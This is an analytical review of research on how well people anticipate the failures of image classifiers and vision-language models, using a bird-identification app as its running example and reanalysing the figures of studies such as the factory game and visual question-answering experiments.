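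Whether an answer is right also depends on which answers are possible. *ViLU* (2025) tested several error predictors on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with texts. One predictor, LVU, which estimates uncertainty from the image, worked well on 13 collections with fixed lists of labels, but on pictures with free-form captions it did no better than a simple confidence measure. *ViLU* concludes that a predictor has to take into account the candidate texts as well as the image. Similarly, a photograph of a willow warbler is easy to identify if the app only has to choose between a warbler, an owl and a duck, but hard if the list includes the chiffchaff, which looks almost the same. A user who doesn't know that chiffchaffs exist can't tell from the photograph that it is hard to identify.

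Other errors come from missing knowledge. Vo and colleagues measured how often four vision-language models recognised a species but still got a fact about it wrong. On questions about plants and animals, the models recognised the species but lacked the fact in 51–64% of cases, depending on the model. In another 13–21%, they gave the right answer only when the question named the species. They failed to recognise the species in 6–26% of cases. The researchers had removed every question that any of the models could answer without the picture, so these figures make the models look worse than they would in ordinary use, but most of the errors still came after recognition.

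Vo and colleagues then tried to predict the errors before the model began to answer. They trained small programs, called probes, on the model's internal state. They scored each probe on how well it predicted whether the answer would be right in cases where the model had recognised the subject. Perfect prediction would score 100, and random guessing scored 29.6. A probe of the part of the state that represents the image scored only 36.0. A probe of the last few positions of the prompt, where the model has processed both picture and question, scored 62.7. The useful signs were mostly in how the model handled the question, so a person looking at the photograph would probably have seen little warning of an error.

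Image-based probes did better on recognition itself, scoring 86.7 against 74.5 for guessing. They were very good at telling artificially degraded pictures from pictures of species the model did not know, scoring 97.0 against 31.4. But Vo and colleagues degraded the pictures using only blur, noise, compression and lower resolution, and they warn that their method may not cover occlusion or unusual viewpoints.

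A birdwatcher who asks only for a bird's name doesn't have to worry about other facts the system may lack. If she also asks what the bird eats or whether it is rare in her county, knowing that the system fails under conditions such as occlusion or poor lighting will be little help in deciding whether to believe the answer.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* that the errors of image classifiers differ from those of people in significant and consistent ways, even when the classifier is more accurate overall. A user of a bird-identification app may therefore mispredict its failures if she expects it to fail wherever she finds the bird hard to see. Because the differences are consistent, she might learn them, but only from the app's own errors.

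### The factory game

Bansal and colleagues studied that kind of learning with a task that used no photographs. Players watched objects pass along an assembly line and decided which were defective. An AI called Marvin gave a recommendation for each object, and the player could accept it or click "compute" to get the right answer. After each choice, the player saw the result and the payment.

The researchers decided at random which objects counted as defective, so players could not learn to identify defects themselves. Players could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong. Like the birdwatcher, they had to judge an adviser on a question they could not answer. Marvin's errors followed a hidden rule about visible features. For instance, it might be wrong about every small circle.

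For each version of the game, Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They then removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were clicking at random. People who tried but failed to learn the rule would also have scored badly, so the remaining results probably make learning look easier than it was.

On average, players came closer to the best possible score as the game went on. In one worker's game, objects had three visible features and Marvin failed on small circles of any colour. She lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on those. She still trusted Marvin on small blue circles, lost money on them, and eventually learned to override it there too. She began treating small circles as one category only after another mistake on a small red one, and then played perfectly. Most of her wrong decisions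 came before round 45.

Her early rule was too narrow because it included a colour that had nothing to do with the errors, so it would miss errors on objects of other colours. A rule can also be too broad. If a player overrides the system on all small objects when only small circles are a problem, the player also rejects correct answers.

Bansal and colleagues varied the rule in three ways. The first was its complexity. They wrote rules as lists of alternatives, each of which combines several features. "Red and square" is one alternative. "Red and square, or small and circle" is two:

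(red ∧ square) ∨ (small ∧ circle)

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Players earned less when the rule had two alternatives.

The researchers also varied the number of features that players could see. Scores generally fell as this number rose, presumably because each extra feature adds possible explanations for an error. With the number of visible features fixed, scores rose when the rule behind the errors involved more of them. The researchers think this happened because the errors became more specific.

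The third variation, which matters most for photographs, made Marvin's errors partly random. In the versions described so far, Marvin was wrong exactly when the rule applied. In two others, it was wrong only 85% or 70% of the time when the rule applied, and never otherwise. Players improved over time in both, but more slowly when the errors were more random. The 70% version had more rounds in which Marvin was right but fewer than half of the players trusted it.

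In the last version, Marvin was wrong 85% of the time when the rule applied and 15% of the time when it did not. Players hardly improved, and their share of correct decisions stayed close to 50%. A player who knew the rule would still have predicted Marvin's successes and failures with 85% accuracy.

The payoffs may explain part of this. When Marvin never errs outside the rule, accepting an answer there earns 4 cents. With a 15% chance of error, accepting earns only 1 cent on average (4 − 20 × 0.15), and about one answer in seven loses the player 16 cents. A cautious player who had learned the rule might still have overridden almost everything, just like someone who had learned nothing. Recording players' predictions separately from their choices would have distinguished the two.

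### From small circles to hidden birds

If the rule for errors is "occluded and badly lit" instead of "small and circle", the app fails only on photographs that are both. The user will see it correctly name birds behind twigs in full sunshine and birds in the open at dusk. She may conclude that neither twigs nor dusk matters, or she may blame the kind of bird, as the factory worker blamed the colour red.

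Chandrasekaran and colleagues' four conditions form a different sort of rule, because any one of them is supposed to be enough:

occluded ∨ cluttered ∨ badly lit ∨ oddly posed

A rule that the system fails when there is occlusion, clutter, difficult lighting or an unusual pose has four alternatives of one feature each. The factory game compared rules with one and two alternatives of two features each. The rule with two alternatives was harder to learn, but single features should be easier to spot than combinations, and the game does not show which effect would be stronger.

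Real systems also make some errors where any such rule predicts success, and get some cases right where it predicts failure. In the invented example, the app errs on 5% of the clear photographs and 30% of the occluded birds. The gap is 25 percentage points, compared with 70 in the version of the game that players failed to learn. The birdwatcher's lesson is also more awkward than "Marvin is usually wrong about small circles", which was true in that version, because she has to learn that the app is wrong about occluded birds too often for her needs even though it is usually right about them.

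The game was easier than birdwatching in several other ways. Its features were few and had clear values, whereas a bird can be slightly or mostly hidden. If each of three features has two values, there are only eight kinds of object, and a player can learn them one by one without finding the rule. A user can't do this with photographs of wild birds, because no two are alike. Players also got immediate feedback on every choice. In photographs, the conditions often occur together, as they do in a hedge at dusk. A user can then learn to distrust the system on hedges without knowing which condition causes the errors, so she won't know whether to trust it when she photographs a bird on a cluttered but sunny beach.

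The game was harder in one respect, because a player has no reason to suspect small circles more than large squares and so has to consider every possible rule. A birdwatcher who already suspects that the system fails more often on hidden birds needs experience only to confirm the idea and to learn how large the effect is. If the idea is wrong, though, she has to unlearn it.

Researchers have done little work on cases between this game and real systems. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people could use an AI to generate diagrams. The AI failed on 10%, 30% or 50% of tasks, and its failures were on either easier or harder ones. People used it less when they saw more errors. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, which surprised the researchers. They left the question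 of whether people easily learn such uneven patterns to future work. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026), a paper on human-AI teams, notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

### Rare failures

However regular the errors are, people need to see some of them to learn the pattern. An app that is wrong 5% of the time will make an average of 2.5 errors in 50 photographs. If those errors are spread evenly over four failure conditions, that is about 0.6 errors per condition. Even if every error falls under one of the four and the user finds out about all of them, she has a 53% chance of seeing no errors from a particular condition and a 4% to 5% chance of seeing at least one from each of the four.

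The table shows how this changes with the error rate, again assuming that errors divide evenly among the four conditions and occur only when one of them is present.

| Overall error rate | Errors expected in 50 photographs | Chance of seeing no errors in 50 | Photographs needed for an average of ten errors per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | almost 0% | 200 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 8% | 800 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 61% | 4,000 |

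Someone who photographs ten birds every weekend would need about a year and a half to reach 800, and the company may well have updated the app by then. The more accurate the app, the less opportunity a user has to learn its remaining weaknesses. She also has less need to learn them, unless a single error would do serious harm.

To learn that occlusion matters, the user has to compare how often the app fails on occluded and clear birds, so she has to keep some count of its successes as well as its errors. If the app fails on 30% of occluded birds and 5% of clear ones, a typical set of 50 photographs contains ten occluded birds with three errors and 40 clear birds with two. If she remembered only the errors, two of the five would be on clear birds and contradict the rule. In about one in seven sets with ten occluded birds, she would see at most one error on those birds.

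A researcher or app designer can get round the shortage of errors by showing people more of them than they would normally meet. Han and Zhang did this with their mentors, which received equal numbers of right and wrong answers in every batch of training images. A person who practised on 50 photographs selected this way would see plenty of failures under each condition. But unless someone told her the real error rate, she might conclude that the app is wrong half the time and override far too many of its answers.

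## What do people expect before they have seen the system fail?

Someone who has never used a bird-naming app may expect it to fail on a photograph taken at dusk because she can't make out the bird herself. If the app works well in the dark, a regular user would learn from experience to trust it on such photographs.

In the 2017 version of their paper, Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured how well newcomers predict an AI's failures, as a baseline for judging what experience adds. They told 88 people only that the AI had been trained to answer questions about images, then asked them to predict whether it would answer correctly. The AI was a 2016 model that chose every answer from a list of 1,000. Participants judged 1,000 image-question pairs. The questions came from about 1,400 common ones in a standard collection. An answer counted as correct if at least three of ten people had given the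 same one.

Participants predicted the outcome correctly 59.88% of the time, slightly less than the 61.52% they would have scored by always predicting success. They were too optimistic, expecting success on 75.46% of the pairs when the system succeeded on 61.52%. Their balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight, was 54.24%, against 50% for always predicting success.

These figures are enough to work out how many errors the participants foresaw. Let *s* be the share of the model's right answers that they expected to be right, and *f* the share of its wrong answers that they expected to be wrong. Then

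0.6152*s* + 0.3848*f* = 0.5988

½(*s* + *f*) = 0.5424

which gives *s* ≈ 0.79 and *f* ≈ 0.30. Participants foresaw about 30% of the errors and doubted about 21% of the right answers. Of the answers they doubted, 47% were wrong, compared with 36% of those they trusted. Newcomers had some discrimination, but not much.

Participants were particularly wrong about counting. They often expected the model to get questions with numerical answers right, but it had no mechanism for counting and tended to answer "2" to "how many" questions. They may have found the counting easy and assumed that the model would too, or they may have thought that computers are good with numbers, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

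In a later experiment, some participants received no feedback on whether the AI's answers were right, and their comments show where some predictions came from. One found it "pretty easy to see what animal it was" and guessed that the AI would get 90% of the animals right, "unless there were multiple animals in the same photo", which is close to a rule about clutter. Another thought that brighter colours would help.

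In a separate study, 173 people guessed the model's exact answer correctly 24.81% of the time. Always guessing "yes", the model's most common answer, would have been correct 15.79% of the time. For 300 of the 1,000 image-question pairs, the researchers had chosen the question at random, so the model often had to answer questions about things that were not in the image. People had little basis for predicting its answers in those cases, because a person would have objected to the question.

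People who have never used a particular system may still know similar ones. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention that a researcher in visual question answering scored 80% on a shorter version of failure prediction without feedback, while a researcher from another area of computer vision scored 60%. The gap is consistent with the idea that knowing similar systems helps, but two people are very little evidence. Many people who try a new recognition app today have used other AI systems, so their expectations may differ a lot from those of the 88 participants in 2017.

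### Assuming that machines see as people do

Newcomers probably base their predictions on what they know best, their own eyesight. In *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, Mueller (2020) calls the expectation that an AI has the same kind of intelligence as a person "cognitive anthropomorphism". Nass and colleagues had argued earlier that people treat computers as they treat other people, and Mueller extends this idea from social behaviour to perception and thinking.

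Mueller considers the assumption common and often wrong. People cope well with occlusion because they infer the hidden parts of an object from the visible parts. They also usually recognise an object whichever way it is turned, which Mueller attributes largely to their sense of its three-dimensional shape, and they can generally recognise it against an unfamiliar background. Both rotation and unfamiliar backgrounds impaired the image classifiers of the time. Someone who easily recognises a dog behind a fence would therefore have seen no reason to expect a classifier to fail on it.

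The wording of an answer can mislead people in a similar way. A person who doesn't know a dog's breed says "dog". Many classifiers could not do this, because the 1,000 categories they had learned included more than 100 types of dog and about as many kinds of bird, but no plain "dog" or "bird". They had to name a breed even when the dog was unfamiliar. Mueller points out that an answer like "Chesapeake Bay Retriever" can suggest a precision and confidence that the system does not have. If an app answers "Blyth's reed warbler", a birdwatcher may assume that it has ruled out the more common warblers, because a person who gave that name probably would have.

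Bos and colleagues had described a similar habit more favorably in 2019, calling it "effective anthropomorphism". According to Mueller, they argued that assuming an AI works like a person can be an effective way to form a first mental model of it. Mueller accepts this but warns that the assumption can also lead to wrong predictions. It may be better than no first guess and still fail in many cases. Its accuracy depends on how often people and machines find the same pictures hard.

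*The Unreasonable Ineptitude of Deep Image Classification Networks* (Mueller, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) found that people's expectations of image classifiers matched human errors more closely than they matched the classifiers' real performance. The study compared people with six popular classifiers on pictures of ten categories of tool, altered in 17 ways. None of the alterations substantially impaired people, but almost all of them made nearly every classifier worse, often catastrophically. Training on altered pictures helped the classifiers but did not make them immune.

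Cognitive anthropomorphism would explain this result, but so would the simpler belief that AI is generally good at recognising tools. People made few errors on the altered pictures, so someone who projected their own eyesight onto the AI would have made much the same predictions as someone who held that belief. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need pictures that are hard for people but easy for classifiers.

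The same problem affects *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022), which proposed that people project their own beliefs onto an AI when they have no explanation of its decisions. For each of 89 photographs, 41 people guessed which of two labels a classifier had chosen, one of which was always the true label. The classifier had labelled only 30 of the photographs correctly, but participants picked the true label 73% of the time. The study deliberately included many misclassified photographs, so participants would probably have guessed more accurately on an ordinary set.

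Yang and colleagues also modelled how this starting belief changes when people receive an explanation, in this case a map of the parts of the picture that influenced the classifier. For a photograph *x*, a label *c* and a map *e*, the belief that the classifier chose *c* is

*P*(*c* | *e*, *x*) = *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) *P*(*c* | *x*) / Σ *p*(*e* | *c′*, *x*) *P*(*c′* | *x*)

where the sum covers both labels. *P*(*c* | *x*) is what people believed without the map. The term *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) is larger the more closely the map resembles the regions that people themselves marked as important for that label. Someone who starts with a belief of 0.73 in the true label will change her mind only if the map fits the wrong label more than 2.7 times as well, since 0.73/0.27 ≈ 2.7.

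On photographs the classifier had got wrong, a second group of 46 people, who saw the maps, matched its choice more often than the first group did, by about 14 percentage points. Across all the photographs, the model's predictions correlated strongly with people's answers, at 0.86. People can revise an optimistic first guess, but they need more evidence when that guess is stronger.

### How far human and machine errors coincide

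Liu and colleagues found that the overlap between human and machine errors depends on whether one starts with the human errors or the machine errors. They used small pictures in ten categories, three sets of human labels and 13 classifiers. The human labels were about 82% accurate, and the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 84.5% to 90%.

When the researchers sorted the pictures by how hard the classifiers found them, human accuracy hardly changed. A line fitted to accuracy against the classifiers' confidence had a slope of 1.00 for the classifiers but only 0.11 for people. They then sorted the pictures by how hard people found them, measured by how long people took to label each picture and how much they disagreed about the label. Both people and classifiers did worse on the pictures that people found harder.

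This partly supports Bos and colleagues. A newcomer has good reason to doubt a system on pictures she finds hard. But many of the system's errors are on pictures people find easy, and she won't expect those.

Another result in the same study shows how much human and machine errors overlap. One classifier was right on 84.96% of the pictures, a set of human labels was right on 81.88%, and at least one of the two was right on 95.82%, so both were wrong on 4.18%. The human label was therefore wrong on 28% of the pictures the classifier got wrong and on 16% of those it got right. Someone who predicted a machine error wherever the human label was wrong would have had a balanced accuracy of 56%. That is close to the 54% newcomers achieved in the 2017 study, although the systems and tasks were different.

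A second classifier was a much better guide to the first one's errors. Liu and colleagues chose the partner that gave the best combined result, meaning the one that shared the fewest errors with the first. It was still wrong on 51% of the pictures that the first got wrong, compared with only 3% of those the first got right. Disagreement between two apps is therefore a warning worth taking seriously, but agreement is weaker reassurance than it seems because both may have made the same mistake.

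People who label pictures for pay also make careless mistakes unrelated to how hard a picture is, so comparing human and machine errors would understate how similar the underlying difficulties are. The researchers warn that their results may not hold for other collections of pictures.

Some evidence suggests that people can anticipate strange machine errors. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used pictures designed to mislead classifiers. Many were abstract patterns that a classifier had confidently labeled as familiar objects. In the first experiment, participants chose between the classifier's label and a random one, and they picked the classifier's label 74% of the time, when chance was 50%. People did about as well with photographs that a classifier had mislabeled because of a small disturbance in one corner, such as a subway train it had called a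 milk can.

Participants in these experiments knew that the machine had given a surprising answer to every picture, and they had to work out which wrong answer it gave. A birdwatcher has to work out whether the answer will be wrong, and someone can be good at the first task without being good at the second.

The agreement was also weaker than it appears from the 74% figure. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and ran new experiments. In one, people chose among four labels for each of ten patterns. When the other three labels were random, people agreed with the classifier 49.8% of the time. When those labels also fitted the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A classifier took one pattern, a glowing orange curve, for a volcano, but to people it could as easily have been a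 lighter, a missile or a table lamp.

Two of Zhou and Firestone's experiments bear more directly on whether people project their own perception. In one, they asked participants to think like a machine and choose its label for each picture from 48 options. In the other, they gave a different group the same pictures and options but asked, "What is this?" According to the reanalysis by Dujmović and colleagues, the first group chose the classifier's label for 10.12% of the pictures and the second for 9.96%, while guessing would give about 2%. Trying to think like a machine made almost no difference to how often people chose its label, as we would expect if they predicted the label by asking themselves what they saw. The similar averages don't prove that they did, because the two groups could still have chosen different labels when they disagreed with the machine.

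### Newcomers and the four conditions

Neither the 2017 study nor the one by Yang and colleagues reports newcomers' expectations separately for occlusion, clutter, lighting and pose. But if newcomers judge the system by their own eyesight, they should make different mistakes about each condition.

People who assume that a system sees as they do would underestimate how often older classifiers fail on unusual poses, though they would be roughly right about Gemini 1.5. They would also underestimate GPT-4o's errors in counting partly hidden objects and overestimate its errors in answering questions about very dark scenes. Clutter is harder to judge, but the participant who worried about several animals in one photograph was reasonable to do so. As recognition systems get better at what people find easy, the assumption becomes safer for bright, clear pictures but may become less safe for dark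 ones.

Participants in most of these studies could usually name the object themselves, so they could judge how hard an image was by asking whether they would have got it right. The birdwatcher can't do this, because she would get most birds wrong even in a perfect photograph. She can judge only how well she can see the bird, so a sharp photograph of a willow warbler looks easy to her if she doesn't know that the chiffchaff looks almost the same.

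## Does seeing a system's errors make people better at predicting them?

Newcomers predicted only about 30% of the errors made by the 2016 model that answered questions about photographs. In a separate experiment, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested whether feedback improves such predictions. They gave each participant 100 photographs and a single question, and the participant predicted for each photograph whether the model would answer correctly. The seven questions used across participants were about the kind of animal, the time, what the people were doing, whether it was raining, the type of room, the number of people and the colour of an umbrella.

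After each of their first 50 predictions, people in the feedback group saw whether the model had been right, along with a running score of their own predictions. They then made predictions about 50 new photographs without feedback. Another group made predictions about 100 photographs without any feedback, so practice at the task can't explain a difference between the groups.

On the last 50 photographs, people without feedback were right 62.66% of the time and people with feedback 75.75%, a difference of 13.09 percentage points. Always predicting success would have scored 58.29%. The session took about ten minutes on average, so if the gain came from learning failure conditions, people can learn them quickly.

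These figures set limits on how well participants told errors from successes. If *s* is again the share of the model's right answers that they expected to be right, and *f* the share of its wrong answers that they expected to be wrong, then for the feedback group

0.5829*s* + 0.4171*f* = 0.7575

Even if these participants never doubted a right answer (*s* = 1), they must have foreseen at least 42% of the errors. Their balanced accuracy was between 71% and 79%, compared with 55% to 68% for people without feedback. Feedback therefore improved discrimination as well as the raw score across the seven questions together.

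### What people could learn without looking at the photographs

Each participant had the same question for every photograph, so feedback also taught them how often the model got that question right. For example, the model counted badly, so a participant assigned "How many people are there?" could have noticed that it kept failing, then predicted failure for all the remaining photographs without looking at them.

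To see how much this could matter, suppose the model gets four of the questions right 80% of the time and the other three 30%. After 50 rounds of feedback, each participant knows whether the model usually gets her question right, and she makes the same prediction every time.

| Questions | Model is right | Participant always predicts | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four easier ones | 80% | success | 80% |
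| Three harder ones | 30% | failure | 70% |
| All seven | 58.6% | | 75.7% |

These participants would score almost the same as the feedback group. As a group, they would show good discrimination across the seven questions, even though each participant treats all her photographs alike and so shows none individually.

People could score this well from base rates alone only if they made the same prediction almost every time. If they predicted failure as often as it happened but chose the photographs at random, they would be right only 63.7% of the time, hardly better than the group without feedback. In a later experiment with baseball photographs, people did scatter their predictions of failure, although they would have scored higher by predicting success every time.

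The published results don't show how much of the gain came from base rates, because Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the model's success rate only for all seven questions combined. If the model was right about 58% of the time on each question, base rates could not have raised anyone's score above 58%, and participants must have learned something about the photographs. If the rates differed between questions, as in the example, participants may have learned nothing about the photographs.

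The difference matters for the birdwatcher because she always asks the same question, so she needs to know which of her photographs will cause errors. Someone who asks many kinds of question, as blind users of these systems often do, could benefit just from knowing that the system is good at naming rooms but bad at counting.

The researchers also trained programs to predict the model's errors, mostly on about 81,000 examples. The programs' scores offer some indirect clues, but the researchers reported them only as context for the human scores.

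| What the program used to predict errors | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its top answer | 60% |
| Its five highest confidence values | 61.43% |
| The question and the image (a version of ALERT) | 65% |
| The question and a map of the image regions behind the answer | 73.14% |
| The model's confidence in each of its 1,000 possible answers | 81% |

The version of ALERT that receives the question can learn how often the model gets such questions right, and it had far more examples to learn from than any participant. If success rates alone were enough to score 75.7%, it should have come close, but it scored 65%. This counts against the base-rate explanation, unless the program was poorly trained. The last row is evidence for that explanation, because accuracy rose by about 20 points when a program could use the model's confidence in every possible answer, and those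 confidence scores also reveal roughly what the question was.

A better check would be to tell some participants only how many of the 50 answers were right, with no feedback on individual photographs. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) used this kind of control on 26 vision-language models instead of people. Each model predicted its own accuracy on one type of visual question from 15 earlier answers. The predictions were off by about 12 percentage points whether the model received the full record of those answers or just the number correct. This isn't surprising, because estimating accuracy depends mostly on the number of correct answers. With people who predict individual errors, the same control would show how much of their improvement depended on feedback about individual photographs.

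### Predicting the exact answer

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also had people predict the model's exact answer, choosing from the 1,000 it could give. People who were shown the model's answer as feedback were right 51.11% of the time, compared with 21.27% for people who got no feedback.

For this task, Chandrasekaran and colleagues do report a baseline in the 2017 version. Always giving each question's most common answer ("dog", "daytime", "standing", "no", "kitchen", "1" and "black") would have been right 31.43% of the time. A person who ignores the photographs can't expect to do better than this. People with feedback scored higher, so they must have used what they saw.

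They may have learned something quite simple, however. Their average during the 50 training photographs was 49.3%. If they started at 21.27%, the score of people without feedback, and then jumped to 51.11%, the jump must have come after about three photographs to produce that average. Gradual improvement over all 50 would have produced a much lower one. Three photographs are enough to discover that the model answers "What time is it?" with "daytime" instead of a clock time. After that, a participant can tell day from night by looking at the photograph. One participant complained of losing points because she couldn't tell which wording the model would use for night and day.

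This kind of knowledge can help to predict errors, but only for someone who knows the right answer. The model usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the photograph showed. Rain is therefore a true failure condition, and a participant who notices the pattern can predict failure whenever she sees rain in a new photograph. Suppose instead that a bird app tends to answer "house sparrow" for small brown birds. The birdwatcher could learn this tendency too, but to know when it leads to an error she would have to recognise the birds that aren't house sparrows, and then she wouldn't need the app.

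The task also differed from ordinary use because the researchers paired questions with photographs at random, as they had for some of the pairs they showed newcomers. In earlier work they cite, about 79% of such pairs made no sense, so participants were mostly learning how the model behaved when no answer could be correct.

### How many people took part

The 2018 version reports 280 participants across all its experiments, each making 100 predictions, but not the number in each group. The 2017 version gives 28 participants for the comparison with and without feedback, but it also describes a design with two people for each of the seven questions, in each of two tasks, with and without feedback, which would make 56. The main results are identical in both versions, so they probably come from the same people.

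Each average therefore comes from 7 or 14 participants. In failure prediction, each person made 50 predictions, so each group made at least 350. If those predictions were independent, a difference of 13 points would be too large to be luck, but predictions made by the same person aren't independent. With one or two people per question, a single careless worker could noticeably change the result for that question. The researchers explain that the sessions were long, which limited them to workers willing to do such tasks, and that nobody could take part twice because they would already know the model.

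### Grouped pictures and explanations

In the 2017 version, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested whether seeing many similar cases together helps people learn the model's patterns. Another 14 people did the exact-answer task, but trained on groups of 4 to 16 photographs to which the model had given the same answer. During training, they guessed that answer correctly 68.7% of the time, compared with 49.3% for people who trained on single photographs. But when both sets of participants later predicted answers for single photographs, those who had trained on groups were right only 41.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the others.

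The researchers attribute this to people paying less attention to the details of each photograph when they look for what a group has in common. An app that shows users a gallery of past mistakes could have the same drawback, because a pattern that seems obvious in the gallery may still be hard to recognise in the next photograph.

Explanations of the model's behaviour didn't help either. Some participants saw bars showing how confident the model was in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. Others saw one of two kinds of map marking the parts of the photograph the model relied on. One kind also highlighted the important words in the question. None of the explanations made a statistically significant difference to either task, whether people saw them throughout, only in training or only in the test. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent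 patterns in the explanations.

With only about 14 people for each explanation and task, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The confidence bars also contained little useful information. A program that used the same five values predicted 61.43% of the results correctly, less than people did with feedback alone. The maps may have contained more useful information, since a program that combined one of them with the question reached 73.14%, but people apparently couldn't extract it.

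### An experiment with a fixed base rate

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, used a classifier that decided whether a photograph was about baseball. Most of the photographs that weren't about baseball showed other sports. The 149 participants saw three blocks of 20 photographs. For each photograph, they gave their own judgement, predicted the classifier's, rated their confidence in the prediction and then learned what the classifier had decided. They were almost always right about baseball themselves, so they could see whether the classifier had made a mistake.

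The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right on exactly 14 of the 20 in every block. A participant who always expected it to be right would therefore score 14, and learning the base rate could not raise a score above that. One group received only feedback. In the second and third blocks, the other group also saw the four photographs most similar to the one being judged, as measured by the features the classifier used.

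| Average number of correct predictions (of 20) | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Feedback, with similar photographs from block 2 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Always expects the classifier to be right | 14 | 14 | 14 |

People who received only feedback never reached 14. They improved a little after the first block, but this may have been because the later photographs were easier to predict, not because they learned. Everyone saw the same set first, and only the order of the second and third sets varied. Everyone also received feedback, so there was no group without feedback to compare them with.

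A score below 14 doesn't mean that people had learned nothing about when the classifier failed. If someone predicts *n* errors in a block and *k* of them are real, her score is

14 − *n* + 2*k*

A participant scores above 14 only if more than half of the errors she predicts are real. If she predicts six errors, the true number, but chooses the images at random, she will find 1.8 real errors on average and score 11.6. With six predictions per block, the feedback-only group's score of 12.0 in the first block would correspond to finding 2 real errors, and its 12.8 in the last block to finding 2.4. If these participants did predict about six errors per block, they did better than chance, but most of their predictions of failure were wrong.

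The group that saw similar photographs would have found just over 3 of the 6 errors in the last block. Its average score of 14.3 was significantly higher than the other group's, but it is less certain that its true average was above 14. If the two groups were about equal in size and their scores varied equally, the test that Glasgow and colleagues report implies a standard error of about 0.2 for each average, so 14.3 is only one and a half standard errors above 14.

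This improvement probably came from people using the four similar photographs as a hint about the one above them, not from experience of the classifier's errors. People who saw the similar photographs predicted better than the feedback-only group when most of those photographs belonged to the category the classifier had chosen, but worse when few did. Glasgow and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement lasted once the hints were gone. A birdwatcher could use hints like these only if the app also named the birds in the similar photographs, because she couldn't sort them by species herself.

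People who saw the hints became worse at recognising baseball themselves. Their accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% in the second and 93.4% in the third, while the feedback-only group stayed at about 98%. On one photograph, 56% of the people who saw hints gave the right category, compared with 99% of the feedback-only group. Users who adopt a system's view of an image to predict its answer may become less able to notice that the answer is wrong.

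The feedback-only group was slightly more confident in its predictions over the last two blocks, although it was less accurate. It rated its confidence at 4.89 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 4.75 for the other group. Confidence was weakly related to accuracy in both groups, and each extra point of confidence went with about 13% higher odds of a correct prediction.

Participants also wrote about 8,000 comments. They commented most often on photographs that the classifier wrongly labeled as baseball, apparently because something about these photographs seemed worth explaining. They wrote these comments before they knew the classifier's decision. One of the more accurate participants had expected bats and gloves to matter but concluded that the playing field and uniforms mattered more. A less accurate one wrote that only their confusion had changed over the course of the experiment.

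### Why the results differ

Two members of this team had worked on the 2019 study by Bos and colleagues, in which people also predicted an image classifier's results. Participants' accuracy rose from 69% to 73% after 137 trials. Glasgow and colleagues nevertheless say that people did not learn to predict the classifier, perhaps because they considered the gain too small to count or to distinguish from chance. The meaning of the gain also depends on how often the classifier was right. If it was right on 75% of the photographs, someone who always predicted success would have been more accurate than the participants were after practice.

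People in the visual question-answering experiment improved far more from 50 training photographs than Bos and colleagues' participants did from 137 trials, so the amount of feedback can't be the main reason for the difference. Base rates are a more likely reason. Knowing the base rate can help a lot when the model usually gets a participant's question wrong, because the participant can switch to predicting failure. In the baseball experiment, where the classifier was usually right in every block, knowing the base rate yielded no more than 14 correct predictions.

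The systems also made different kinds of mistake. The question-answering model had crude habits that people can notice within a few minutes, such as denying that it was raining and giving small numbers when asked to count. The baseball classifier was right on over 90% of photographs in general, but the researchers selected harder cases for the experiment. Many of the photographs most similar to these cases belonged to the other category, so the cases were probably close to the point where the classifier's decision changed. If so, a slight difference could decide the outcome, and 40 examples would reveal no simple rule. This fits with the factory game of Bansal and colleagues, whose players learned regular errors much better than noisy ones.

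My example of unequal question difficulty shows that base rates could explain the entire 13-point gain, but only if people used them unusually consistently. More likely, the gain came partly from base rates and partly from a few patterns in the model's behavior that participants could see because they knew the right answers. Neither would help the birdwatcher much. The baseball experiment is the better test of what she needs, and in that experiment feedback alone produced at most a small improvement.

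### First impressions

Outside the laboratory, users see errors in no particular order, and the order can affect what they learn. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, studied this with a tool that searched cooking videos for actions, objects and places. Students used it to check whether kitchen staff had followed rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students could watch the videos to check whether the tool was right.

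Four of the rules involved things the tool recognised well, such as carrots, and four involved things it recognised badly, such as pineapples. The researchers analysed results from 110 students. About half had started with the rules that showed the tool's strengths, and the others with those that showed its weaknesses, but everyone worked through the same rules.

Students who saw the strengths first made more mistakes about whether the staff had followed the rules than students who saw the weaknesses first. Nourani and colleagues think a good first impression led the first group to rely too much on the tool. But the students who saw the weaknesses first later underestimated how accurately the tool recognised the things it was good at, and they were less confident in these estimates. Both effects were modest. The order accounted for about 6% of the variation between students that the other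 factors left unexplained.

After the main task, each student looked at 12 still images from the videos and predicted whether the tool would match them to a search. They were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The order made no significant difference to this accuracy, though first impressions seem to have changed how good students thought the tool was and how much they relied on it. Explanations of the tool's results made students more confident in their predictions but no more accurate.

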